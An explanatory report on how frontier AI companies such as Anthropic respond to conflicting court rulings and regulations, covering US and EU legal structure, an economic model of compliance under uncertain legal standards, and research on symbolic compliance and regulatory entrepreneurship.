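# How frontier AI companies behave when courts and regulators disagree

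## What conflicting legal signals are and why AI companies face so many

The companies that build the most capable AI models are subject to courts and governments that often contradict each other. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, faced an unusually clear example in September 2026. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes. The label lets the government shut a supplier out of defence contracts. In August, federal trial judge Rita Lin ruled one label unlawful in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other label by two votes to one. Lin's ruling was still in effect that day, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*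 (2026).

Conflicting legal signals are rulings, laws or orders that treat the same conduct differently at the same time, issued by two or more courts, regulators or governments with authority over it. A company that receives them cannot simply obey the law, because it does not know which version will last. It usually cannot wait for the conflict to be resolved either, because a lawsuit over a single practice can run for years, during which an AI company will train and release several generations of models.

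### How US courts make law

The United States has state and federal court systems. State courts hear most disputes under state law, and each state's highest court has the last word on what that law means. Federal courts hear cases under the Constitution and federal statutes, among others. The U.S. Courts' *Court Role and Structure* describes three levels of federal courts: 94 district courts, which hold trials; 13 courts of appeals; and the Supreme Court.

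A district court establishes the facts and applies the law to them. A court of appeals takes no new evidence and checks whether the lower court applied the law correctly. Twelve of the 13 appeals courts each cover a region called a circuit. The Ninth Circuit, for example, covers California and eight other western states. The D.C. Circuit covers only the capital, but it hears an unusually large number of cases against the federal government. Some statutes send challenges to an agency's decision straight to an appeals court. Anthropic ended up in two courts at once because one of the statutes behind its labels led to the D.C. Circuit and the other to a district court.

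A ruling's effect on anyone outside the case depends on the level of the court. A district judge's decision binds the parties but not other judges, and the Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that it does not bind even the same judge in a later case. In *David Shelby v. M. Gelios, et al* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit wrote that even within a single district, "other judges are free to disagree". They often find the earlier opinion persuasive, but a company that wins before one judge cannot be sure that another in the same district will rule the same way.

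A published decision by a court of appeals carries much more weight. It binds every federal trial court in the circuit and later three-judge panels of the same appeals court, until the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes the rule. Rehearing by the full court (en banc) is rare, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's outline of the federal courts. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October 2026, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

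Federal appeals courts do not bind one another. When two of them answer the same question of federal law differently, the result is a circuit split, and the same statute then applies differently in, say, Texas and New York. The Supreme Court can end a split, but it chooses which cases to hear and takes few. It heard arguments in 73 cases in its 2024 term, out of 3,856 filed, while the 12 regional appeals courts published 3,420 precedential opinions in the 2025 fiscal year. These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), which also lists 97 decisions from 2025 that opened or widened splits still unresolved in July 2026. None of the list's 24 topic headings is copyright or AI, but this is weak evidence that the courts agree on AI questions, since few AI cases had reached an appeals court by the end of 2025.

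The conflicting rulings on Anthropic are not yet a circuit split, because only one appeals court has ruled. The government also argues that the two labels are "distinct agency actions" under different statutes, as MLex reported in *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The different statutes do less to explain the courts' disagreement on the constitutional claims. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, but the D.C. Circuit's majority rejected both arguments. Neither court has to follow the other, because an appeal from Lin's ruling goes to the Ninth Circuit.

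Courts also act before they decide a case. A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops a party from acting, or officials from enforcing a law, while the case goes on. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the party asking for one must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order serves the public interest. The losing side can appeal at once. An injunction therefore protects a company based on a judge's prediction, which may turn out to be wrong.

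This protection can be uneven, as Anthropic found in the spring of 2026. Lin had already blocked the government's wider ban on its products, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the other label. The judges did think the company would likely suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Protection is also limited because, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), an injunction generally covers only those who sued. A company that stays out of a lawsuit may therefore still face a law that a court has blocked for its competitor.

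### State law, federal law and executive orders

Legal signals can conflict because courts disagree, and also because the laws they apply come from several governments. The US Constitution ranks highest, and its Supremacy Clause puts valid federal law above state law. Valid federal law therefore displaces conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) divides preemption into several forms. Congress can state in a statute that it displaces state law (express preemption). Preemption can also be implied, either because federal rules fill a whole field, as with nuclear safety, or because state and federal law conflict. The laws conflict when a company cannot comply with both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

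That last form, which lawyers call obstacle preemption, gives judges considerable discretion because they must first decide what Congress was trying to do. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, and has sometimes ignored that presumption. Federal appeals courts have also split over when to apply it. By 2023, Adkins and colleagues report, several had dropped it for statutes with an express preemption clause, while one still applied it in areas that states have historically regulated.

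An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, it has the force of law only if the president issues it under a power granted by the Constitution or a statute. An order alone cannot preempt a state statute, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI*. President Trump's December 2025 order sought a single national AI policy and directed federal agencies to oppose state AI laws, but Congress had passed no statute preempting those laws. *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, called it "far from certain" that the effort would succeed.

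A presidential instruction has practical force despite its low legal rank, because agencies follow it at once and courts rule on it later. When Trump directed every agency in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, eight civilian agencies issued orders to that effect, most of them within hours, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. Anthropic had to sue to undo those orders.

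### How European law differs

The European Union adds a layer of law that has no exact American counterpart. An EU regulation is legislation that applies directly in all 27 member states, without national parliaments having to pass it, and takes precedence over conflicting national law. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is a regulation, so a company that sells an AI model in Lisbon and Helsinki is subject to the same text in both places.

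A national court's ruling has a much narrower reach. When a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 in a dispute over song lyrics, the judgment did not bind a court in Paris, even where both courts interpret the same European rules. To keep interpretations consistent, a national court may refer a question about the meaning of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, and a court whose decision cannot be appealed generally must. The answer guides courts in every member state. Until a court refers a question, national courts can interpret the same rules differently, much as American circuits do.

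### Four kinds of signal

Conflicts of this sort differ in who sends the signal and in what would end it.

- Courts that disagree: in June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco, two days apart, took different views of how an AI model's output might harm the market for authors' books.
- Governments that disagree: the White House wants one light national standard, while legislators have introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the states, by the administration's count in HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework*.
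- A law in force but under challenge or delay: the AI Act took effect in August 2024, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, then due to apply the next August.
- A question that no court with final authority has answered: the Supreme Court has not decided whether training an AI model on copyrighted works without permission is fair use, the US copyright defence that permits some unlicensed copying.

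An unanswered legal question, which lawyers call unsettled doctrine, tends to have the same practical effect as a conflict, though it isn't strictly one. Trial judges give different provisional answers, and the company has to plan for each.

How long the uncertainty lasts depends on the kind of conflict. A higher court or Congress can resolve a disagreement among courts, though this may take years. A conflict between governments may end with a preemption ruling or an election. A delayed law comes with a new date, but a challenged law may be struck down, wasting whatever a company spent to comply. A legal question can stay unanswered after every case that raises it has ended, because a settlement compensates the plaintiffs without resolving the question. Companies have some influence over this, since they decide whether to settle.

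### Why AI companies receive so many

Every large business deals with several regulators. Drug makers, banks and car makers sell in all fifty states, as AI companies do, but Adkins and colleagues note that Congress has passed statutes that preempt state law for those industries. It has passed no comparable statute for AI. States have passed their own AI laws instead, and a federal administration that opposes those laws has had to rely on lawsuits and pressure.

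A general-purpose AI model falls under more kinds of law than most products. It is trained on copyrighted text, talks to children, writes software and helps soldiers, so it can raise questions of copyright, product liability, free speech, consumer protection and military procurement. Judges and officials in each of these fields started from rules written for something else. The same model usually goes on sale in many countries within weeks, so one design decision is subject to all their laws at once. A company can vary its terms of sale by customer or country, but varying the training data would be expensive.

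Timing adds to the problem because courts rule only on actual disputes, one case at a time, while the labs change their products every few months. A ruling on a 2022 training practice may arrive after the company has changed the practice, and the company then has to guess how much of the reasoning applies to the new one.

### The frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Five American-owned labs face most of these disputes. As of late 2026, they differ in ways that affect how a legal threat reaches them.

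- OpenAI, in San Francisco, is a for-profit company under the control of a non-profit foundation, with Microsoft as a large shareholder, and sells above all to consumers around the world through ChatGPT, with a growing business trade.
- Anthropic, also in San Francisco, is a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit) with Amazon and Google among its investors, and sells mainly to businesses and software developers.
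- Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, the listed parent of Google in Mountain View, California, has its own headquarters in London, and reaches users worldwide through Google's search engine, phones and cloud services.
- Meta, in Menlo Park, California, is a listed company that Mark Zuckerberg controls through special voting shares, and it puts its models into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, whose largest advertising markets are North America and Europe.
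- xAI, which grew up in Palo Alto, California, belongs to Elon Musk's Texas-based rocket company SpaceX, and offers its Grok models largely through Musk's social network X.

All five companies have headquarters or large offices in California, so published Ninth Circuit decisions bind their local federal trial courts, and California's legislature can regulate them more easily than any other state's can. Their commercial exposure differs more. Meta and Google cannot easily leave Europe because they have large businesses there. A defence ban hurts a lab in proportion to its government and contractor sales. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that such a ban could cost it several billion dollars of 2026 revenue. Lawsuits by the families of chatbot users mostly threaten companies with a consumer product.

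### Risk-taking, forum choice and safety investment

Outsiders can see how a lab responds to conflicting legal signals through its decisions, including how much legal risk it takes and which forum it chooses. When the law is unsettled, a lab may go ahead with conduct that a court could later find unlawful, pay for a licence or a settlement, or stop. Forum choice means choosing the court, country or legal system in which to have a dispute heard or carry out an activity. For example, a lab can sue before anyone has penalised it, train a model abroad, or hold a product back from a market.

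Safety investment is the hardest of the three to observe. It includes the money, staff and computing power a lab devotes to testing models for dangerous behaviour and building safeguards, as well as its safety framework, the published policy on how it tests for severe risks and responds to them. Labs seldom publish safety budgets that outsiders can compare from year to year, so most of the evidence is indirect, such as a new safeguard, a revised policy or a delayed release. A change that follows a ruling may have been under way before it. Publishing a policy also costs much less than carrying it out, so a lab can respond to legal pressure with documents while its spending stays the same.

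## What economic theory predicts when the legal standard is uncertain

A company that does not know exactly what the law requires still has to decide how much care to take. In theoretical work from the 1980s, several scholars found that this uncertainty can lead a firm that considers only its own costs to take more care than is best for society (overcompliance) or less (undercompliance). The direction depends mostly on how wide the uncertainty is and on what the firm has to pay if it loses in court.

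*Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984), by John Calfee and Richard Craswell, presents the best-known version of the theory to lawyers. The US Federal Trade Commission issued a more mathematical treatment as a working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), and a journal article followed in 1986.

### The model

Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, and h(x) the expected harm to other people, meaning the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost. Each extra dollar of care reduces expected harm, but by less than the one before. The best level of care for society, x*, minimizes x + h(x). At that point, one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

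Under negligence law, a firm pays for an accident only if it failed to take reasonable care, a standard that is meant to be close to x*. American courts often use the Hand formula, which weighs the cost of a further precaution against its benefit. If the firm knew that courts would require exactly x*, it would spend exactly that, because spending less would make it liable for all the harm and spending more would gain it nothing.

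Calfee and Craswell dropped the assumption that the firm knows. In their model it chooses its care first and a court fixes the standard afterwards, so the firm knows only how likely the various possible standards are. Let p(x) be the chance that the court finds x too low and holds the firm liable. The firm then minimises

x + p(x)h(x)

One more unit of care changes this sum by

1 + p(x)h′(x) + p′(x)h(x)

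where h′ and p′ are the rates at which harm and the chance of liability change as care rises. Both are negative. At the social optimum h′ equals −1, so the expression there becomes

[1 − p(x*)] + p′(x*)h(x*)

The bracket is the chance that the firm escapes liability. It is positive, so it pulls care below x*: the firm gets the full saving from cutting a precaution but expects to pay for only part of the extra harm. This is the escape effect. The other part, p′(x*)h(x*), is negative and pulls care above x*, because a little more care makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay for the harm at all. This is the safety-margin effect. Whichever is larger at x* decides whether the firm overcomplies or undercomplies. (Calfee and Craswell measure harmful activity where this account measures care, which reverses the signs and leaves the results alone.)

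The escape effect was already familiar from the economics of crime, where a thief who may go unpunished has less reason to stop. Calfee and Craswell observed that those models usually made the chance of punishment depend on the amount of policing and ignored how bad the conduct was. If worse conduct makes liability more likely, the safety-margin effect appears as well.

### A worked example

Suppose a company that spends x million dollars on precautions causes expected harm of h(x) = 100/(1 + x) million dollars. The social cost, x + 100/(1 + x), is lowest where 100/(1 + x)² = 1, which gives x* = 9. Expected harm is then $10 million and social cost is $19 million. Now suppose the standard the court will apply is normally distributed around 9, so courts are right on average.

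A firm that spends 9 has an even chance of losing, so the escape effect is 0.5. The safety-margin effect is 10, the remaining harm, multiplied by the height of the bell curve at its centre, which is 0.399 divided by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 2 this comes to 1.99, well above 0.5, and the firm overcomplies. With 16 it is only 0.25, and the firm undercomplies. The two effects balance at a standard deviation of 7.98. Solving the firm's problem numerically gives these results:

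| Standard deviation | Care the firm chooses | Chance that the court holds it liable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard known) | 9.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 10.6 | 6% |
| 2 | 11.2 | 14% |
| 4 | 10.8 | 33% |
| 8 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 16 | 7.7 | 53% |

Modest uncertainty produces overcompliance because the possible standards cluster near 9. With a standard deviation of 2, one more unit of care near that level meets an additional fifth or so of them, and the firm avoids liability under each standard it meets. When the standards are spread out, the same unit meets only about one in forty, so a safety margin gives little protection, while the escape effect hardly changes. In the limit, the ruling is a coin toss unrelated to the firm's conduct, so the firm counts half of the harm and spends about 6.1.

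Calfee and Craswell's simulations show the same rise and fall. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, reprints one where the social optimum is 500 and lower numbers mean more care. The firm chooses 476 when the standard deviation is 10, 407 when it is 100, 500 when it is 400 and 626 when it is 1,000. Uncertainty has to become very large before the firm takes less care than is optimal. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, a survey of this literature, likewise concludes that firms usually take too much care unless judges' views vary greatly.

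Undercompliance also becomes likely, even when the uncertainty is modest, if good precautions remove nearly all of the risk. The remaining harm, h(x*), is then small, so a safety margin protects the firm from very little liability.

The undercompliance results are somewhat suspect, though. A bell curve centred on 9 with a standard deviation of 16 puts 29% of the probability on standards below zero, which would mean that courts often require less than no care. The share is still 13% at the switching point. Raskolnikov objects to Calfee and Craswell's widest distributions on this ground, since they imply that outright evasion would often succeed.

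When doctrine is unsettled, a firm may be unsure whether it has any legal duty at all, which is a more realistic way to describe great uncertainty. If the standard deviation stays at 2 but there is only an even chance that the law covers the conduct, the firm's care drops from 11.2 to 9.8, which is still more than the optimum. If the chance is one in four, care falls to 4.1. The fall is abrupt and comes when the chance is about 35%. The model therefore predicts that a lab unsure how much testing a court will demand will behave quite differently from a lab unsure whether courts can demand any.

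### Changing what the firm pays

The example assumes that a losing firm pays for all the harm that occurs. Each row of the next table changes one feature of the example and shows the care the firm would choose with a known standard of 9 and with the two levels of uncertainty used above.

| Assumption | Standard known | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.0 | 11.2 | 7.7 |
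| Firm pays only for harm that the required care would have prevented | 9.0 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Damages are twice the harm | 9.0 | 12.1 | 11.2 |
| Firm's assets cover 40% of the harm | 9.0 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Payment falls due in five years | 9.0 | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| Rivals' gains make care 50% more expensive | 9.0 | 10.5 | 6.1 |

Changes in a firm's other circumstances can affect how much care it takes only when the legal standard is uncertain. If the standard is known, complying is still the firm's cheapest choice despite those changes.

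The assumption that a losing firm pays for everything is also the most disputed part of the model. Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady argued that a negligent firm pays only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. In Kahan's example, retold by Schwartz, the law requires an eleven-foot fence around a cricket ground and the owner builds a ten-foot one. The owner should not pay for harm from a ball that would have cleared eleven feet anyway. On this view, a firm that falls just short of the standard owes very little, so the safety-margin effect vanishes and uncertainty can only reduce care. Schwartz finds this persuasive in principle but suggests that courts may charge a firm for all the harm when they cannot easily tell which part more care would have avoided. That may often be the case with AI, since it is hard to show whether another month of testing would have prevented a particular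 injury. A court that requires the victim to prove this could also award nothing, which would strengthen the escape effect.

The traditional remedy when some offenders escape liability is to set damages above the harm. If half escape, the textbook advice is to double the damages. In the example, doubling leads the firm to spend 12.1 or 11.2, when 9 would be best. Calfee and Craswell showed that under the full-damages rule the right multiplier is smaller, because the safety-margin effect already increases care. The right multiplier is 1.33 with a standard deviation of 16 and 0.40 with a standard deviation of 2, so in the second case damages should be less than the harm. In *Deterrence and Damages* (1999), Craswell again found that the conventional multiplier often misleads. Fixed statutory awards, which US copyright law allows, can also exceed the actual harm and have the same effect on care.

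In practice, two other factors increase the safety margin. A firm that dislikes risk will pay extra to make a large loss less likely. As Schwartz explains, taking more care also improves a firm's chances in court, and the firm then faces fewer cases because victims sue only if they expect to recover more than the lawsuit costs.

### Firms that cannot pay, late judgments and rivals

A firm that cannot pay the full judgment against it is "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that an injurer with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. In the example, suppose the firm has 400 and an accident would cost 1,000 and has probability 0.1/(1 + x), where x is the firm's level of care. The firm then acts as though expected harm were 40/(1 + x). When the standard is unclear, it takes less care than a rich firm would, with x at 9.0 instead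 of 11.2, or 4.4 instead of 7.7.

A clear negligence standard gives the firm a stronger incentive to take care. Complying costs it 9, while the cheapest way to break the rule costs 11.6, so it complies. Breaking the rule becomes cheaper only when the firm's assets fall below 250, a quarter of the possible loss. Shavell proved more generally that under a negligence rule, firms start to take efficient care at some level of assets below the harm, because taking care lets them avoid liability altogether. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however much care it took, the firm with assets of 400 would spend only 5.3 on care.

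Such firms also have little reason to insure. Shavell calculated that the owner of $30,000 who bought full cover against a $100,000 loss would spend seven-tenths of the premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. His *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) examines requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy cover. Either requirement can improve decisions about risky activities but may also shut out small firms whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to increase firms' care if insurers can observe it, and otherwise to weaken their incentive to take care.

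Insuring against an uncertain standard is also difficult because insurers ordinarily rely on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated. A single ruling can raise the required level of care for all of them at once, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of insurance for AI systems.

Delay reduces care, much as a shortage of assets does. A firm that discounts future payments at 15% a year values a payment due in five years at about half its size. In the example, care falls to 9.8 or 5.1. The effect disappears if the court adds interest at the firm's own discount rate, and grows if the executives making the decision expect to leave before the judgment.

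Competition makes care more expensive for a firm. If it tests a model for another two months, it pays its testers and also loses the customers who sign up with a competitor in the meantime. If those lost customers add 50% to the cost of each unit of care, the firm chooses a level of 10.5 or 6.1. Most of what the firm loses, its rival gains, so the best level for society stays close to 9. Competition could do more damage if courts took the industry's habits as the legal standard, because a race between firms would then lower the standard itself. American courts do not have to do that. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) reports that since a 1932 case about tugboats they have asked what practice would be reasonable, even where few firms follow it. The paper argues that many frontier labs may already be open to negligence claims.

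### The value of waiting

In the model, the firm chooses once, before the court rules. In practice, a firm can often delay a decision until it knows more. If an investment cannot be undone, delay has a value of its own, which economists call the option value of waiting.

Suppose a state law under challenge would require a lab to build a reporting system that costs 60 and has no other use. The lab thinks the law has an even chance of surviving and expects a ruling in a year. If the law survives, building the system now would save the lab 150 in penalties, including 20 for the first year. Building now therefore has an expected value of half of 150, minus 60, or 15. If the lab waits, it builds the system only if the law survives, saving 130 in penalties at a cost of 60. The expected value of waiting is half of 70, or 35. The lab does better to wait, even though building now also has a positive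 expected value.

Let q be the chance that the law survives, K the cost that the lab cannot recover, and E the penalties it would run up while waiting. Waiting is better when (1 − q)K is greater than qE. Here (1 − q)K is 30 and qE is 10. A preliminary injunction against the law lowers E, which makes waiting more attractive, and a long wait for a ruling raises E.

Only costs that the lab cannot recover count towards K. A filing system designed for one state's law is useless if that law is struck down, so a lab has good reason to delay building one. Staff who test models for dangerous behaviour are useful under almost any law, so the case for delaying that spending is much weaker. The same reasoning favours caution when the risky step cannot be undone. A lab that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back if a court later finds the release unlawful, whereas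 a lab that waits can still release them later.

### Rules, standards and useful uncertainty

If uncertainty distorts care, lawmakers could try to write clearer laws. Legal scholars distinguish rules, which settle in advance what the law requires, from standards, whose requirements courts decide afterwards. A duty to report a serious incident within a fixed number of days is a rule, and a duty to take reasonable care is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to write but standards cost more to use, since each company must work out what the law means for it and each court must do so again. People are also more likely to act as the law intends when it costs them little to find out what it says.

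By this reasoning, rules are worthwhile when many people face the same decision many times, because a rule has to be written only once. Frontier AI fits this poorly because there are few labs, and a detailed rule about testing might be out of date before it had governed many decisions. But each of those decisions is large, so the loss from guessing wrong about a standard is large too.

Lawmakers who keep a standard could instead adjust it to account for the firm's reaction. In the example with a standard deviation of 2, courts that wanted the firm to spend 9 would have to aim at a standard of about 6.5. Calfee and Craswell suggested corrections like this but were cautious about them, because little is known about how changing a standard's wording affects jury decisions.

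Some scholars defend legal uncertainty. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, note that care costs some firms more than others. They argue that a clear standard leads firms with very different costs to choose the same level of care, while an unclear one lets each firm vary its care with its own costs. They call this effect the smoothing channel.

Suppose the worked example also includes a firm for which care costs half as much and another for which it costs twice as much. Ideally, the low-cost, original and high-cost firms would spend 13.1, 9 and 6.1 units on care. Under a clear standard all three spend 9, and the total social cost is 61.5. If the standard is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 16, they spend 11.2, 7.7 and 5.1, and the total falls to 59.6, close to the minimum of 58.9. With a standard deviation of 2, the total is 61.9, slightly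 worse than under a clear standard. The benefit depends on the amount of uncertainty, which nobody controls.

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci also describe projection, in which firms judge what is reasonable partly from their own situation. A firm that can take precautions at low cost therefore assumes that courts will expect a lot of them. This effect seems less likely to matter among a handful of labs that watch each other closely.

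Firms mostly dislike legal uncertainty. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), Baker and Raskolnikov found that it leaves firms worse off when larger violations bring a greater chance of enforcement or a heavier penalty, but can benefit them when they act only with advance approval from a cautious regulator. The two use this result to explain why large corporations will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. A lab that asks for a single national AI law may therefore want certainty more than leniency, although a request for clarity can also hide an interest in weaker rules. In *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* (2016), Muchmore warns that arguments for legal certainty are rarely neutral about who gains. He adds that a steady, moderate level of uncertainty is probably better than large swings between certainty and uncertainty.

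Raskolnikov defends clear law on different grounds. Courts and regulators often don't know the socially best level of care, so he asks how likely a firm's conduct is to be judged lawful. On that measure, theory mostly predicts that clearer law makes firms more likely to comply. In the worked example, too, the chance of liability rises steadily with the standard deviation. The pattern broke down in nine of the forty simulations he checked, always at levels of uncertainty he considers implausible. He also expects legal advice about a vague law to become steadily more permissive unless the government intervenes, because clients press their lawyers to approve cheaper forms of compliance.

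### What the model leaves out for a frontier lab

The largest omission is harms that no company could pay for. Shavell gave the example of a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses but whose owner had only a hundred million in assets. The owner might build a plant that should not exist, and then spend too little on safety. In the worked example, a firm whose assets cover 1% of the possible loss takes no care, whether the standard is clear or not. Some of the harms that safety frameworks address, such as those from a biological weapon built with a model's help, could exceed the assets of even the richest lab. Money also cannot compensate people who have died. For risks of this size, the prospect of a lawsuit gives a lab much too little reason to be careful, and its conduct depends on other factors, such as regulation before release, its reputation and the views of its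 staff.

The model also assumes that a firm can adjust its care in small steps. Many of a lab's legal decisions are closer to yes or no, such as whether to train on a disputed set of books or whether to release a model in Europe. Schwartz describes separate models of such choices, in which court errors in either direction reduce compliance. Suppose that the damages for breaking the law are 100. If courts never err, a firm complies whenever compliance costs less than 100. If courts wrongly clear a fifth of offenders and wrongly punish a fifth of those who comply, a firm expects to pay 80 if it breaks the law and 20 if it complies, so it complies only if compliance costs less than 60. The safety-margin effect does not arise in these models, because a firm making a yes-or-no choice cannot comply a little more than the law requires.

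Conflicting signals also violate the assumption that more care always makes liability less likely. If one government penalises a lab for restricting its product and another penalises it for failing to, extra caution raises the risk of liability to the first and lowers the risk of liability to the second. The lab may then face liability whether it is very cautious or not cautious at all, and it has to weigh which authority can hurt it more.

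It is unclear how well these predictions describe real firms. Schwartz found no evidence on how often courts err in setting standards or on how firms respond when they do. Almost two decades later, Raskolnikov judged that economists had made little progress on legal uncertainty since the 1980s. The formulas are a better guide to the direction of a firm's incentives than to their size.

Finally, firms in the model can make liability less likely only by taking more care, but real companies have other ways. Thorough documentation helps in court, and according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, audit records can help defend a company even when the certificate itself carries little legal weight. Some of this paperwork reflects real precautions, and some may be symbolic compliance, meaning visible policies that leave conduct unchanged. A company can also settle before a court fixes the standard,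 or bring the dispute before a court it expects to be friendlier.

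## How firms choose courts, locations and forms of compliance

Legal scholars and sociologists have studied how firms influence what counts as compliance, try to change the law, choose the court that will judge them, and limit where a strict rule applies to them.

### When firms define compliance themselves

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited American employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, uses a national survey of 346 organisations to model how employers filled that gap with visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and written rules against discrimination, and how these spread.

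Edelman argued that firms end up defining compliance when a law is ambiguous, regulates their procedures and is weakly enforced, according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024). The Civil Rights Act was such a law, and the federal agency responsible for its employment rules could not sue private employers until 1972. An office or a written policy is the easiest response for outsiders to see, and other employers copy it if it survives legal challenges. This symbolic compliance can persist even if the employer doesn't treat anyone differently.

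Firms' own solutions later influenced the courts. In 1999 Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger traced the history of internal grievance procedures. Employers adopted them believing they would protect against lawsuits, whatever their effect on discrimination, and some judges began to treat them as evidence of a reasonable effort to comply. In two 1998 cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence to some harassment claims. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. Employers usually rely on a written policy and a complaint procedure to show reasonable care.

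In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) examined roughly a thousand federal rulings on employment discrimination. They found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the existence of grievance procedures, evaluations and anti-harassment policies, often without asking whether these worked. Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016) develops the broader argument that a law's meaning comes partly from the firms it regulates.

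Giving firms legal credit for written policies can reduce safety, as the worked example from the economic model illustrates. With a standard deviation of 2, the firm spent 11.2 on care and had a 14% chance of liability. Suppose, as an invented addition, that judges treat a written policy as 4 units of care, although it prevents no harm. The firm then spends only 7.7 on real care, less than the social optimum of 9. Expected harm rises from 8.2 to 11.4, yet the chance of liability falls to about 9%. The firm would pay up to 3.6 for the policy.

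A visible compliance structure may still be useful. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tested this in 2006 with three decades of data on 708 private workplaces. Diversity training and evaluations did little to increase the share of women and black men in management. Making particular people responsible, through staff, committees or plans, produced the broadest gains. But Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* found little evidence that internal compliance structures reduce misconduct in areas ranging from environmental to securities law, even though American law reduces penalties for firms that have them. Whether a policy is symbolic therefore depends on who has to carry it out and what they can stop, and an AI lab's safety framework can sensibly be judged the same way.

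### Building a business on unsettled law

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes companies for which changing the law "is a significant part of the business plan". While most corporate lobbying protects a business that is already legal, a regulatory entrepreneur enters a business whose legality is in doubt and counts on resolving the doubt in its favour. A regulator's reliable promise not to enforce a rule helps such a company as much as repealing the rule would.

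Uber, the ride-hailing company, is the main example. Most large cities limited the number of taxis and fixed fares, so Uber's legality was questionable when it began. It reportedly ignored an order to stop from regulators in San Francisco, its first city. In Paris it kept a service running after a new law made it illegal, and paid the drivers' fines. Meanwhile it cut prices, sometimes below what it paid drivers, to grow before officials could act and become what commentators called "too big to ban".

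The company then used its customers to put pressure on officials. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop, Uber hired lobbyists and sent its users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds wrote in. Within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone, and Uber received a temporary permit some weeks later. In 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit Uber's growth in New York, users sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan. New York did cap new licences for ride-hailing cars in 2018.

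Barry and Pollman argue that, to succeed, a business must be able to add users quickly and reach them easily, and those users must care enough to act. It helps if many users are affluent, because American policy follows the preferences of high earners more closely. It also helps if others have sympathetic stories to tell, as Uber's drivers did.

A company's response depends as much on the law as on its business. It can treat a modest fine as a cost, but the threat of prison changes the decision. Some states make it a felony to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, and payment start-ups have been more cautious there. Local laws are easier to change than national ones because political fights cost less and a company can choose where to start. When Portland, Oregon, resisted Uber, the company opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in Portland's suburbs.

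Popular support helps companies much less before federal judges, who have life tenure. Napster, a music-sharing service, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both lost copyright cases in federal court and went bankrupt. There are exceptions, such as the makers of video recorders, who won in the Supreme Court in 1984 by one vote. But US copyright law, which governs the training of AI models, is the kind of national law that regulatory entrepreneurs have found hard to change.

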